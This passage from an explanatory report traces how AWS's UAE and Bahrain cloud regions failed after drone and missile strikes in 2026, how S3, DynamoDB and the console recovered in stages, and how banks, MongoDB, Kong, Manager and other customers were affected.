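The earlier posts had given customers less reason to worry about the third zone. On 1 March AWS had mentioned "objects" and a fire at the first site, but it blamed only a power problem for the second zone's failure. At 08:52 UTC on 2 March it described a single "localized power issue affecting multiple Availability Zones", although it designs its zones to draw on separate power supplies. An enemy that has hit two zones may well hit a third, whereas a power fault in one zone does not usually make a fault in another more likely. Customers with servers in mec1-az1 had to wait more than 17 hours after AWS confirmed the second failure to learn that an attack had caused both outages.

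In the statement AWS said mec1-az1 was operating normally, apart from some services that depended on the damaged zones. But it called the situation in the Middle East "unpredictable" and recommended that customers consider backing up their data and perhaps moving to another region. At 09:04 UTC (13:04) it told them to "take action now to migrate". On Monday afternoon it had recommended regions "ideally in Europe", but now it suggested the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific, depending on customers' needs for speed and where they could legally keep their data.

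### The order of the repairs

AWS could not quickly repair the buildings, so it looked for ways to restore services through software while the two zones were still down. According to the joint statement, it prioritized S3 and DynamoDB because restoring them would allow many other services to recover. It was writing updates to let S3 run on the equipment that still worked, and repairing damaged DynamoDB tables so that customers and other AWS services could read and write to them again.

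At the same time, AWS updated the software of other services to reduce their errors, rerouted traffic for its web console, and prioritized tools for backing up and moving data. It warned that some services would not fully recover until it had repaired the buildings.

At 05:13 UTC on 3 March (09:13), AWS reported progress on the control planes of DynamoDB and S3 in a post preserved by Pingoru. It said that customers would not notice the progress on DynamoDB's control plane, but that it needed this system to restore the service. It still expected that fully restoring power and connectivity would take at least another day.

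### New files worked while old ones did not

S3 recovered in stages. At 09:04 UTC (13:04) AWS wrote that uploads (PUT requests) and listings of stored files (LIST) were improving, but that downloads (GET) would not fully recover until it had restored the damaged infrastructure. At 12:58 UTC (16:58), according to Pingoru's copy of the post, it added that customers could now download newly uploaded files. Many downloads of files from before the attack were still failing.

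AWS did not explain this order, but it fits what its engineers have said about S3's design:

| Request | What it needs | State on 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| LIST | The index | Improving by 09:04 UTC |
| PUT | The index, and working disks with free space | Improving by 09:04 UTC |
| GET, for a new file | The index, and the disks that received the file | Working by 12:58 UTC |
| GET, for an old file | The index, and enough of the disks that held the file before the attack | Errors continuing |

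Listing files requires only the index, according to Markle. The index servers hold copies of whole entries, so the surviving zone may have had a nearly complete index even though the majority was gone. AWS could then have brought the index back into use by changing the software, as in the appointment example. The updates AWS described, which let S3 "operate within the current infrastructure constraints", may have included such a change.

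S3 can store a new upload without the damaged zones by cutting the file into fragments and writing all of them to disks that still work. But the fragments of an old file are wherever S3 put them before the attack. If S3 had spread them evenly over the three zones, two thirds of them were on disks without power.

On Tuesday evening, a doctor at the clinic could have uploaded an X-ray and opened it again a minute later. Last month's X-rays would also have appeared in the list, with their names and dates, but opening one might have produced an error. That error would not have meant that AWS had lost the file, because the disks in the damaged zones might still have been intact. AWS already knew that some data might be damaged, since it had written on Monday that restoring the two zones would include "a careful assessment of data health" and storage repairs if necessary. In September it was still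 working to recover the region's shared services, according to a later post preserved in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*

The new files may have had less protection than usual. AWS did not say where S3 was storing them, but mec1-az1 was the only zone in the region running normally. If all of a file's fragments were there, losing that zone could have destroyed the file. AWS had strongly advised customers on Monday to send new files to another region.

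### Why DynamoDB took longer

At 09:04 UTC on 3 March, while S3 was improving, AWS wrote that it had "not yet seen meaningful improvement" in DynamoDB. It did not give a reason, but Elhemali and colleagues' description of the database suggests three possible ones.

DynamoDB cannot accept new data as easily as S3 can when old data is unavailable. S3 can store a new X-ray on any working disk because each X-ray is a separate file. A new booking in the clinic's DynamoDB table belongs to a particular partition, whose three replicas are already in particular places. If two of them are in the damaged zones, the partition cannot accept the booking, even if mec1-az1 has plenty of free space.

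The database's normal method of repair also needs a working leader. When one replica fails, the leader adds a temporary replacement that holds only recent changes, which takes a few seconds. A full replacement takes several minutes because the database must copy all the partition's data. With two of the three replicas gone, the last one cannot get the votes it needs to become or remain the leader. A separate system called autoadmin normally detects and replaces unhealthy replicas, and it also carries out all of the control plane's work. AWS was still repairing the control plane on 3 March, so it had to fix autoadmin before using it to repair customers' tables.

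Finally, the surviving replica might have missed recent changes, as the copy in zone C did when it still showed the appointment at 9:00. If AWS had put such a replica back into service without checking, the clinic could have lost bookings that the database had already confirmed. Out-of-date entries in a database that other AWS services rely on could have caused further faults in those services. Checking for missing changes takes time. AWS has not described what checks it made.

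Some tables may have kept more replicas than others. DynamoDB had about 17 hours between the two failures to replace the replicas it had lost in the first zone. A partition had two replicas left after the second failure if its replacement was in mec1-az1, but only one if it was in mec1-az3. AWS has not published how many tables were in each situation.

### Rationed servers and a rerouted console

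On the morning of 2 March, customers could not start any new servers in the region. On 3 March, AWS wrote that it was still throttling launches, accepting only a limited number of requests. So it had begun to allow some launches in the meantime, but its public posts do not record when.

AWS would relax the limit only once S3 and DynamoDB had fully recovered and there was enough capacity for new servers. The second condition was hard to meet. Suppose, for illustration, that each zone has room for 1,000 servers and customers normally use 700 in each. When two zones fail, their customers need 1,400 replacements, but the third zone has room for only 300 more. Without a limit, the customers with the fastest software would take all 300 within minutes, and AWS might have none left for its own repairs.

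Limits also protect damaged systems from being overwhelmed by repeated requests. Bornholt described how this can happen in the talk that Kazuya transcribed. If a request passes through three layers of software and each layer tries three times before giving up, one customer request can become 27 requests (3 × 3 × 3) at the bottom layer. If that layer was failing because it was overloaded, the extra requests slow it further, causing more timeouts and retries. On 3 March, AWS was advising customers to keep retrying failed requests, so its systems had to handle retries on top of unusually high demand. AWS did not give this as its reason for rationing servers.

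The AWS Management Console, the website through which customers control their systems, was easier to restore. At 10:53 UTC on 2 March (14:53), AWS confirmed that the loss of two zones had disrupted both the console and the command line interface (CLI), which lets customers control their systems with typed commands. AWS had partly restored the console by 21:36 UTC (01:36 on 3 March), and by 09:04 UTC on 3 March (13:04) it described the console as operational, with errors on some pages.

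AWS did this with what it called "network-level changes", which directed traffic away from the damaged infrastructure, but it did not publish the details. The console mainly sends requests to other services, so AWS could move its traffic without first recovering customers' data. For the same reason, the console could work while other services in the region were down. Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026), an incident notice for the software company's customers in the region, reported at 10:21 UTC (14:21) that the console was operational but most of the underlying services were still offline. The clinic's staff could sign in and see their appointments table listed, but still get an error when they tried to open it.

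### The last detailed public post

AWS published its last detailed update at 16:14 UTC on 3 March (20:14), about 34 hours after its first post about the second failure. By then customers could upload files to S3 with fewer errors, list files and download newly uploaded ones. The console worked except for some pages. AWS had not restored either damaged zone. Many older S3 files were unreadable, DynamoDB still had high error rates, and the recovery of Lambda, Kinesis, CloudWatch and RDS depended on S3 and DynamoDB. AWS was still rationing new servers.

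The post reported no progress since the 12:58 UTC update and repeated that update's sentences about S3 and DynamoDB word for word. AWS wrote that it expected DynamoDB to improve "over the coming hours", as it had at 09:04 and 12:58 UTC. Its later updates were private, so it never publicly confirmed that DynamoDB had improved, and its 30 April post did not mention the service.

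## Bahrain: from one damaged zone to the loss of the region

The Bahrain region took about a month to fail, whereas the UAE region lost two zones within a day. One Bahrain zone lost power on 2 March, a second was having problems by 23 March, and by 1 April at least one large database provider had nothing running in the region. Customers there had several weeks to copy their data abroad, compared with about 17 hours in the UAE.

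### One zone without power, 2 March

At 05:56 UTC on Monday 2 March (08:56 in Bahrain), AWS reported errors in one zone, mes1-az2. At 07:09 UTC (10:09) it blamed a "localized power issue", the phrase it also used for both UAE zones. It first mentioned a drone in its joint statement on the two regions, more than 18 hours after reporting the errors. Kong had told its customers about "significant physical infrastructure damage" in both the UAE and Bahrain at 11:27 UTC (14:27), almost 13 hours before AWS's statement, but did not explain how it knew.

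AWS wrote that the drone struck "in close proximity" to one of its buildings, and an Associated Press report in Fortune also said it landed nearby. A near miss can stop a data centre because some of the equipment it depends on stands outside. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists cooling units and diesel generators among these exposed parts, and quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who said that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. This fits AWS's statement at 14:23 UTC (17:23) that recovery would take at least a day because the building and its cooling and power systems needed repair.

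Virtual servers, virtual disks and database servers in mes1-az2 stopped working or had high error rates. Pingoru's *Multiple services — me-south-1* (2026) preserves AWS's posts about its response. By 09:03 UTC (12:03), AWS had moved traffic for most of its services to the other two zones. It said customers' existing servers there were unaffected, but some customers still had errors when creating or changing servers, as customers in the UAE had the day before. AWS fixed the server and network controls for the healthy zones by 14:23 UTC, about eight and a half hours after its first post. At 18:52 UTC (21:52), it confirmed that customers could move their Elastic IP addresses out of the damaged zone.

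Two other problems affected customers who had prepared for the loss of a zone. First, at 07:09 UTC AWS reported delays in sending changes from Route 53, its DNS service, to the sites in Bahrain that answer DNS requests. If a clinic in Manama had changed its DNS record to direct patients to a working spare server, some patients' phones would still have tried to connect to the failed server until the change reached those sites.

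The other problem affected RDS databases that customers had set up to run in several zones so that they would survive the loss of one. AWS wrote at 14:23 UTC that it had improved the availability of these databases "while operating with the impaired Availability Zone", which implies that some had been less available than they should have been. AWS did not say how many were affected.

Kong's experience also suggests that the healthy zones were working less smoothly than AWS's posts implied. Kong was moving its Middle East service from the UAE to Bahrain that day, and at 17:26 UTC (20:26) it reported that "critical AWS services are not responding" there. It did not name the services, which began working again at about 19:00 UTC (22:00).

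### AWS's advice to copy data abroad

AWS at first told customers in Bahrain to use the region's other zones. Over the next day and a half it moved towards telling them to leave:

| AWS's post (UTC) | Time in Bahrain | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 07:09 | 10:09 | Use the other zones |
| 2 March, 10:41 | 13:41 | For immediate recovery, restore snapshots or start new servers in another zone or region |
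| 2 March, 14:23 | 17:23 | Consider exporting databases in the damaged zone as a precaution |
| 2 March, 22:29 | 3 March, 01:29 | Consider backing up data outside the region |
| 3 March, 00:22 | 03:22 | Consider backing up data now and possibly moving to another region |
| 3 March, 06:27 | 09:27 | Copy S3 files and other critical data to another region |
| 3 March, 16:40 | 19:40 | Move to another region now |

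At 16:17 UTC (19:17 local time) on 2 March, about six hours before AWS first suggested backups outside the region, MongoDB advised customers with databases in Bahrain to start copying their snapshots to another region.

At 06:27 UTC on 3 March, AWS posted links to instructions for two ways of copying S3 files and to a script for setting up the copying quickly. Cross-Region Replication copies files that customers upload after they turn it on, while Batch Replication copies files already stored. A clinic that turned on only Cross-Region Replication would have copied its new X-rays out of Bahrain but not its existing ones.

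At 14:02 UTC on 3 March (17:02 in Bahrain), AWS was still recommending that customers start replacement servers in Bahrain's undamaged zones or another region. Less than three hours later, it urged them to leave and said in the same post that it would send further updates privately.

The damaged zone did not come back into service in March. MongoDB's notices, which cited AWS, listed one impaired zone in Bahrain throughout the first half of the month and again on 18 March. On 20 March, Kong said that its service was running on fewer zones than usual and that some customers might see occasional slowness or errors.

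### The disruption of 23 March

On 23 March the Bahrain region had new problems. Alkira noticed trouble in a zone it called AZ0 at 13:07 UTC (16:07 local time), and said AZ1 had been out of service since 1 March. AZ1 must be mes1-az2, because AWS first posted about that zone late on 1 March in US Pacific time, so AZ0 was a second zone. Alkira gave no date for the 13:07 problem, but it published the notice at 02:01 UTC on 24 March, so the previous afternoon is by far the most likely. Kong reported rising errors at 23:19 UTC on 23 March (02:19 on 24 March local time).

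Amazon confirmed a disruption to its Bahrain region only after Reuters asked about it. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon Says AWS’s Bahrain Region Disrupted Following Drone Activity*, reports that a spokesperson blamed drone activity in the area. Amazon did not immediately tell Reuters whether a drone had hit its building or something nearby, and it gave no details of the damage or of how long the disruption would last. Reuters dates the confirmation to Monday 23 March in San Francisco. BTW Media gave the date as 24 March, probably because Monday evening in San Francisco is already Tuesday in Bahrain.

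w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) found on 24 March that AWS had not posted about Bahrain on its public dashboard since 3 March. The outlet could not tell whether new drone activity had caused the disruption or whether the earlier one was continuing. Alkira's notice makes a continuation less likely, since the new trouble was in a different zone.

A fire on about the same date may or may not have involved AWS. Arab Times' *Bahrain Civil Defence Extinguishes Fire After Reported Iranian Attack* (2026) reported on 24 March that firefighters had put out a fire at a company's facility and that the authorities blamed it on "Iranian aggression". They did not name the company, and nothing else connects the fire to a data centre. It was unclear whether a direct attack or debris from an intercepted weapon had caused it.

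Over the next three days the problems worsened for at least some customers. On 25 March MongoDB repeated that one Bahrain zone was impaired and said it would post again on 1 April. But at 21:35 UTC on 26 March (00:35 on 27 March in Bahrain) it warned that customers could not modify their database clusters there, and that the clusters might not work normally.

### The fire of 1 April

On 1 April, Bahrain's interior ministry said on X that civil defence teams were fighting a fire at a company's premises, and blamed the fire on an Iranian attack. Virgin Radio Dubai (2026) reproduced the post, which did not name the company or mention casualties.

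The Financial Times, citing one person familiar with the situation, reported that an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations in Bahrain, according to *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.

Several outlets identified the building as the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's largest telecoms company, in the town of Hamala. Kanchwala (2026), in *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services*, cited local media for this and wrote that missiles had struck a site that also hosted AWS equipment. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) cited the Financial Times and said that Batelco managed AWS systems in the region. But Oneindia's *Iranian Missiles ‘STRIKES’ Bahrain* (2026)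 noted that Bahrain's authorities, Batelco and AWS had not confirmed the reports. Kanchwala later wrote that other media alleged a confirmation by Bahrain, but the ministry's post does not name a company.

The timing is also uncertain. Oneindia's page is timestamped 02:37 in India on 1 April, which was 00:07 in Bahrain. If that time is right, the strike it describes probably happened late on 31 March. The ministry may have been describing the same fire some hours later, or a different one.

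The Batelco identification is plausible but unconfirmed. Even if correct, it does not show that the strike hit one of the region's three zones. Cloud companies often put network equipment in telecoms companies' buildings, separate from the data centres that hold customers' servers, and none of the reports describes what AWS kept at Hamala.

At 16:02 UTC (19:02 local time) on 1 April, MongoDB reported that databases in AWS's Bahrain region were not running, and that customers could not change them, move them to another region, back them up or restore them. It had no way to recover data stored only there. At 19:48 UTC (22:48 local time) on 2 April, Kong announced an outage of unknown length and blamed it on "the operational loss of AWS datacenters in the region".

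### When did the second zone fail?

AWS wrote in September that the region became unavailable after "the disruption of a second Availability Zone in April". Alkira had reported trouble in a second zone more than a week before April began. The other evidence comes from customers' notices and a leaked memo:

| Date | Source | State of the Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March, 13:07 UTC | Alkira | Problems with services in a second zone |
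| 23 March, 23:19 UTC | Kong | Rising error rates |
| 25 March | MongoDB, citing AWS | One zone impaired |
| 26 March | MongoDB | Customers cannot change clusters, which may not work normally |
| 1 April | MongoDB | No databases running |
| 2 April | Kong | Outage with no expected end |
| 3 April | Amazon memo, as reported by Big Technology | One zone "hard down", another "impaired but functioning" |
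| 15 September | AWS | Second zone disrupted in April |

In its notice of 25 March, MongoDB cited AWS and linked to the dashboard, which AWS had not updated since 3 March. The notice is therefore probably not evidence that the second zone was still healthy.

The memo helps to reconcile the dates. *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an article in the technology newsletter Big Technology, quotes the memo as telling Amazon staff that each of the two regions had one zone completely down and another that was damaged but still working. A damaged zone that was still working would have caused the errors that Alkira and Kong saw on 23 March. Alkira said it had noticed an "issue with services" and did not report that the zone had gone down.

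Most likely, then, drone activity damaged the second zone on 23 March, the zone kept running in part, and AWS lost it in April. The fire of 1 April is the obvious candidate for the cause of that loss, but no source establishes this. MongoDB's post on 1 April was its scheduled weekly update, so its databases could have stopped at any time after the evening of 26 March. Kantrowitz does not date the memo. If Amazon wrote it after the fire, the second zone was still partly working after MongoDB and Kong had lost their services, and it failed completely some days later.

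The exact day cannot be established unless AWS publishes it. Pingoru marked the Bahrain incident as "resolved" on 21 April, which is misleading because AWS announced nine days later that the whole region was unavailable.

It is also unclear what happened to the third Bahrain zone. As in the UAE, losing two zones would have been enough to stop services such as S3. But in the UAE, servers in the remaining zone kept running, and AWS wrote on 30 April that some customers' systems there still worked normally. On the same day it described Bahrain simply as unavailable. AWS has said the damage in Bahrain "spanned multiple Availability Zones", which could mean two or three.

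### The time customers had to leave

Late on 2 March, AWS first suggested that customers in Bahrain back up their data outside the region, almost three weeks before the disruption of 23 March. Two zones were working until then, which should have been enough for customers to copy their S3 files abroad, along with any snapshots of disks in mes1-az2.

If the clinic in Manama had 10 terabytes of scans in S3 and could copy them at one gigabit per second, the copy would take about 22 hours. A clinic in the UAE that started the same copy when the first zone failed would have moved roughly three quarters of its scans before the second zone failed 17 hours later. The clinic in Manama could have finished the copy, checked it, and spent the rest of March setting up servers and practising the switch.

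AWS wrote in September that "most" customers moved out before the region became unavailable. It gave no number, and the claim is hard to check from outside. Those customers may not have held most of the data, since small customers usually have less to move. In early April, Amazon had said more vaguely, in a blog post quoted by Kantrowitz, that "a large number" of affected customers were already running their applications elsewhere.

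In the internal memo, AWS told staff to reduce its own services in both regions to the minimum needed to support customers moving out, and to free as much capacity as possible for customers. It also warned staff not to expect normal levels of redundancy.

By late March, some MongoDB customers could no longer move their clusters out of Bahrain. On 2 March MongoDB had offered customers the choice of moving their cluster to another region or adding servers in another region to it. Both options require modifying the cluster, and MongoDB said on 26 March that this was no longer possible in Bahrain. In the same notice it strongly recommended moving to another region. Customers may still have been able to use backups at that point, because MongoDB was offering to keep their Bahrain snapshots for longer. By 1 April it had withdrawn that offer for Bahrain.

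AWS's silence on its public dashboard made it harder to judge how much time remained. AWS may have warned affected customers privately on or after 23 March, but any such messages are not public. The dashboard showed strong advice to leave, dated 3 March, but no sign that a second zone was now in trouble. Customers who had decided in early March that one damaged zone was an acceptable risk therefore had no new public information from AWS with which to reconsider.

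### Iran's stated reasons

The Iranian news agency Fars wrote on Telegram in early March that Iran had deliberately targeted Amazon's Bahrain data centre to find out what part such centres played in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". AWS declined to comment on this claim, according to Kahn.

The US military uses AWS. Kahn writes that this includes running Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, for some intelligence work, and that several news organisations had reported its use during the strikes on Iran. But nobody has shown that any of this work ran in the Gulf data centres, and it is not known whether the attacks affected US military computing. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, two researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consider it highly unlikely that Iran knew either. They argue that Iran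 could have had little confidence of weakening US forces this way, and that the attacks served mostly as a message to companies that support those forces.

The researchers also suggest motives unrelated to military computing. Damaging American data centres hurts the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest and puts pressure on technology companies that matter to the US stock market. It also interrupts banking and payments, which makes ordinary people feel the war. Iran may have wanted several of these effects.

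On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps threatened 18 companies by name, accusing them of providing data used to target Iranians for assassination. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) and Kanchwala both give the full list. It includes Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and Palantir, as well as companies outside the technology industry such as Boeing and JPMorgan Chase. Amazon is not on the list, although Business Today reported that it was among the threatened companies. That report may have confused the list with an earlier one. According to RUSI, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included AWS after the first attacks in March.

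On 2 April the Corps said it had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon data centre in Bahrain in response to the killing of Iranians. Tasnim reported the Corps as saying the Amazon site had been "destroyed". bne IntelliNews could not verify either claim. It also mentions that the Corps claimed on 4 March to have hit the Bahrain data centre. That claim probably refers to the 2 March strike, since AWS customers reported no new failure in Bahrain on 4 March.

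### Was AWS the target?

The case for deliberate targeting is strongest in the UAE. AWS says that drones directly struck two of its buildings there, and two accidental hits on the same company's data centres would be a considerable coincidence. RUSI's researchers judge it "highly likely" that Iran meant to hit them, because its strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and its drones can easily hit something as large as a data centre. Their chronology is wrong, though this does not affect their argument about precision. They place both UAE strikes before sunrise on 1 March and the Bahrain damage later that morning, but AWS reported the first strike in the afternoon, UAE time, and the Bahrain outage the next day. They may have read AWS's "4:30 AM", which was Pacific time, as local time.

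The physical evidence of deliberate targeting is much weaker for Bahrain on 2 March, even though Fars named this site. A drone that landed nearby could have missed the data centre or hit its intended target. RUSI's researchers attribute the damage to debris from a nearby strike and limit their judgement about intent to the UAE. On 23 March Amazon mentioned only drone activity in the area, which leaves the same doubt about the target.

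The evidence of intent is stronger for the attack reported on 1 April, because the Corps threatened American companies beforehand and claimed the strike on Amazon afterwards. The interior ministry confirmed that an Iranian attack had started a fire at a company's premises, and the Financial Times' source said that Amazon's operations had been damaged. But the Corps had an interest in claiming a success against an American company, and neither Amazon nor Bahrain has publicly confirmed which building was hit.

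## Customers: who went down, who kept running and why

Whether a company stayed online depended mostly on whether it already had a recent copy of its data, and servers ready to take over, outside the damaged region before the attack. People in the UAE first noticed the failures in banking, payment and delivery apps. The companies behind those apps disclosed little, while companies that sell software to other businesses published far more. The public record overrepresents failures because companies whose systems kept working had no reason to post incident notices.

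### Banking, payment and delivery apps

On Monday 2 March, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB) told customers on X that a "region-wide IT disruption" had made its mobile app and contact centre unavailable. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* (2026) reproduces the post and adds that the bank sent customers with urgent transactions to its branches. ADCB restored the app on Wednesday 4 March after 48 hours, according to Khan's *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* (2026). Cash machines, web banking and the bank's corporate platforms stayed available, and ADCB said the disruption had not compromised customers' data or accounts.

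ADCB did not give a cause for its app's 48-hour outage, but the timing points to AWS. The outage ended on Wednesday, so it must have begun on Monday, the day the UAE region lost its second zone. An app spread over all three zones could have survived Sunday's fire and failed the next morning. However, ADCB has not said how it had arranged its systems, and The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) described the link between the banks' outages and AWS as unclear.

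Emirates NBD, Dubai's largest bank, reported only "temporary delays" in phone banking and its WhatsApp service. First Abu Dhabi Bank reported intermittent disruption to internet and mobile banking. On 5 March the UAE's central bank said the country's banks were operating normally, according to The National's *UAE banks and financial companies operating normally, central bank says* (2026). ADCB's app had come back the day before.

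Alaan, which supplies companies with payment cards and expense software, was the clearest about the cause, telling customers that an AWS outage in the UAE had cut off its web dashboard and mobile app. Customers could not submit receipts, even by email or WhatsApp, but their cards still worked and money they paid into their accounts still arrived. IBTimes UK wrote that users of Alaan and Hubpay, another payments company, "couldn't complete transactions", which contradicts what Alaan told customers about their cards.

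Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery app, also went down. Its co-founder Mudassir Sheikha said on Tuesday 3 March that its services were back. Hubpay and the investment app Sarwa reported problems and later restored their core functions, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*.

| Company | What it confirmed | Cause | Back in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADCB | Mobile app and contact centre down | The bank cited a "region-wide IT disruption" | 4 March |
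| Emirates NBD | Delays in phone and WhatsApp banking | Link to AWS unclear | Date unclear |
| First Abu Dhabi Bank | Intermittent disruption to internet and mobile banking | Link to AWS unclear | Date unclear |
| Alaan | Web and mobile apps down, cards working | The company blamed AWS | By 4 March |
| Hubpay | Disruption to its service | Press reports blame AWS | By 4 March |
| Careem | Services restored | Press reports blame AWS | 3 March |

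The dates for Alaan and Hubpay come from *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*, which the business news site EnterpriseAM appears to have published on 4 March. The article reported that affected services were recovering as they moved to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia, but did not say where each company had moved its services.

EnterpriseAM, a news site that also used AWS, went down. Its staff moved the site to another AWS location and restored the missing data by hand from their local systems. AWS still could not reliably retrieve S3 files from before the strikes at the time, so these local copies put EnterpriseAM in a better position than companies that kept everything in the UAE region.

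### Kong's month in Bahrain

Kong chose Bahrain as its fallback when the UAE region failed, but AWS also had outages there. Customers of Kong's product Konnect run gateways, or data planes, which carry traffic between their programs. Kong hosts the control plane, where customers set the rules that the gateways follow. The UAE outage affected the control plane, so customers could not change their rules, but gateways that were already running kept passing traffic.

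Kong reported new errors at 06:31 UTC on 2 March (10:31 in the UAE), as the second UAE zone failed. At 15:26 UTC (18:26 in Bahrain), it was moving the service to Bahrain's two healthy zones and expected to finish within a few hours. Two hours later, it found that important AWS services there were not responding, so it withdrew its estimate and asked AWS about other failover options.

Kong then restored the service in pieces:

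| Kong's post (UTC) | Time in Bahrain | What customers could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 17:36 | 20:36 | Connect new gateways and download existing rules, but not change them |
| 2 March, 21:35 | 3 March, 00:35 | Use the web interface for the main products again |
| 2 March, 22:45 | 3 March, 01:45 | Change users' permissions, with a delay of up to 15 minutes |
| 3 March, 05:35 | 08:35 | Use almost everything, with usage statistics several hours late |

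The read-only copy in the first row was a sensible stopgap. A gateway needs its rules to start, so the copy let customers replace crashed gateways, even though nobody could edit the rules. Customers could not make changes for about 15 hours, from the new errors until the web interface returned.

Kong took longer to notice that some DNS records for its Kubernetes software, which customers use to run large numbers of programs, still pointed to the UAE. Affected customers got server errors until Kong corrected the records at 10:30 UTC on 5 March (13:30 in Bahrain), more than two days after it had reported that all its services had moved.

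Kong's Bahrain service lasted a month. After the region's second zone developed problems, Kong announced an indefinite outage on 2 April and encouraged customers to move to its sites in the EU, Australia, India or the United States, so it had had other regions available from the start. Kong did not explain why it picked Bahrain. Staying in the Middle East might have mattered to customers who needed fast connections or could not store data further away. But by the time Kong began its move to Bahrain, AWS had already reported an outage there that would take at least a day to repair.

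### Databases with and without a copy elsewhere

MongoDB hosts databases for thousands of other companies, so its notices show how different arrangements fared on the same damaged infrastructure. On 2 March MongoDB sorted its customers by where they kept the servers in their cluster:

| Location of the cluster | MongoDB's assessment on 2 March | Position on 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| UAE only | Possibly unavailable, with backups impaired | Two zones still impaired; customers should move now |
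| Bahrain only | Should be working, perhaps with less capacity | Not running, with no way to recover the data |
| Several regions, at least one healthy | Little or no impact for some customers | Not discussed separately |

MongoDB told customers in the last group to direct their applications to the healthy region. Their data were already there, so they did not need to copy anything from a damaged zone.

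One option MongoDB offered, adding "electable nodes" in another region, could restart a cluster that ran only in the UAE. Electable nodes are servers that can vote for the primary, the one server that accepts changes, and can become the primary themselves. If a cluster has one server in each of three zones, losing two zones leaves it without the majority it needs to elect a primary. Adding one server in Frankfurt gives it two working servers out of four, one short of the three votes it needs. Adding two gives it three out of five, enough to elect a primary and start accepting changes again.

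This method can recover a database without repairs to a building, but only if the last server still works and can send its data abroad. It can also lose recent changes that never reached that server, as in the earlier example of the moved appointment.

On 1 March Snowflake told UAE customers who replicated their data to fail over, and it repeated this advice in six more posts by the evening of 2 March. It warned that customers in the UAE might be unable to sign in, run queries or manage their data. Customers without replication had nothing to fail over to, and the expected wait grew from several hours to a day or more. Snowflake listed "Business Continuity" among the affected components but did not say whether the problem stopped anyone from failing over.

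Customers who relied only on Red Hat's notices would have started leaving the region about nine hours after AWS first advised it. The notices were for customers who run programs on ROSA, a service that Red Hat and AWS offer jointly. On 1 March Red Hat told them to move work from the damaged zone to another one, as AWS was also advising. At 13:37 UTC on 2 March (17:37 in the UAE) Red Hat named two failed zones but still recommended moving to another zone. Customers had been unable to start new servers anywhere in the region that morning, and AWS had recommended another region almost five hours earlier. At 17:52 UTC (21:52) Red Hat told customers to carry out their disaster recovery plans and restore from remote backups in another region, ideally in Europe.

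Aiven, another company that hosts databases, went further and stopped customers from creating anything new in either region. It recommended moving existing databases out and said it would reopen the regions only after AWS confirmed that they were fully restored and stable. This kept customers from creating more databases that they might later have to move, but it also meant they could not start replacements nearby.

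### Manager and the missing 20 hours

Manager is accounting software that small businesses use to record invoices, receipts and payments. Its cloud version for the Middle East ran in AWS's Bahrain region and failed on 2 March, after the first Bahrain zone lost power. Users describe the outage in the thread *I am getting error that my site not found* (2026) on Manager's forum. They saw a message on the website to restart their server, but the restart button did not work. The service later returned for at least some of them, and one wrote that he would make a backup immediately.

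Manager stayed in Bahrain for another three weeks. The service went down again during the disruption of 23 March, and its developer, who posts as Lubos, decided to leave. In the thread *Lost all transactions made on the 23.03.2026* (2026), he explained that he would normally have waited for AWS to avoid losing data. With no estimate for Bahrain's recovery, he moved all the customers hosted there to Europe and restored their accounts from a backup about 20 hours old, held in another region.

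Several users noticed missing data before they saw the explanation. One reported that everything had worked all day on the 23rd, but the next morning that day's entries were missing for all his companies. Another had completed five bank reconciliations (checks that a company's books match its bank statements) and had to redo them.

If Manager failed at about the time Kong's errors rose, 02:19 on 24 March in Bahrain, a backup made 20 hours earlier would date from around 06:00 on 23 March, before most offices opened. That would explain why people lost almost exactly one working day. Manager did not publish its backup schedule, but daily backups would fit this timing.

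For some users, losing 20 hours of work was a nuisance. One wrote in the thread *My Company page is giving an error on cloud version* that redoing a day's work was no problem. Others had no record outside Manager. A user who had entered receipts there as customers paid could not tell who had paid or how much. Such a company can ask its bank about transfers, but a cash payment may have left no other record.

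As far as Lubos knew, the missing entries still existed on AWS equipment in Bahrain. He promised to let users download them if the region came back, and said this would not overwrite or duplicate anything they had entered since. Some companies stopped using Manager while they waited for the download. Lubos advised them to re-enter the data because he suspected that Bahrain would take a long time to recover. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported AWS's September announcement that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain, so the 20 hours of entries are lost unless Manager retrieved them before then.

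Manager's recovery was still one of the better ones. The small company had no spare servers running abroad, but it restored its service within about a day because it had paid for a second copy elsewhere. It could have avoided the loss by copying everything at a quiet hour and moving in the three weeks after AWS told customers to leave Bahrain.

### SadaPay's three days without an app

SadaPay, a Pakistani payment card and money transfer company, also ran its systems in Bahrain. According to Dawn's *Sadapay says app unavailable after Amazon Web Services disrupted in Bahrain* (2026), the company said on 24 March that the region had been disrupted since the first strikes, and that conditions had worsened overnight and taken down the app for all users. Like Kong and Manager, SadaPay kept running after losing one zone but failed when a second had problems.

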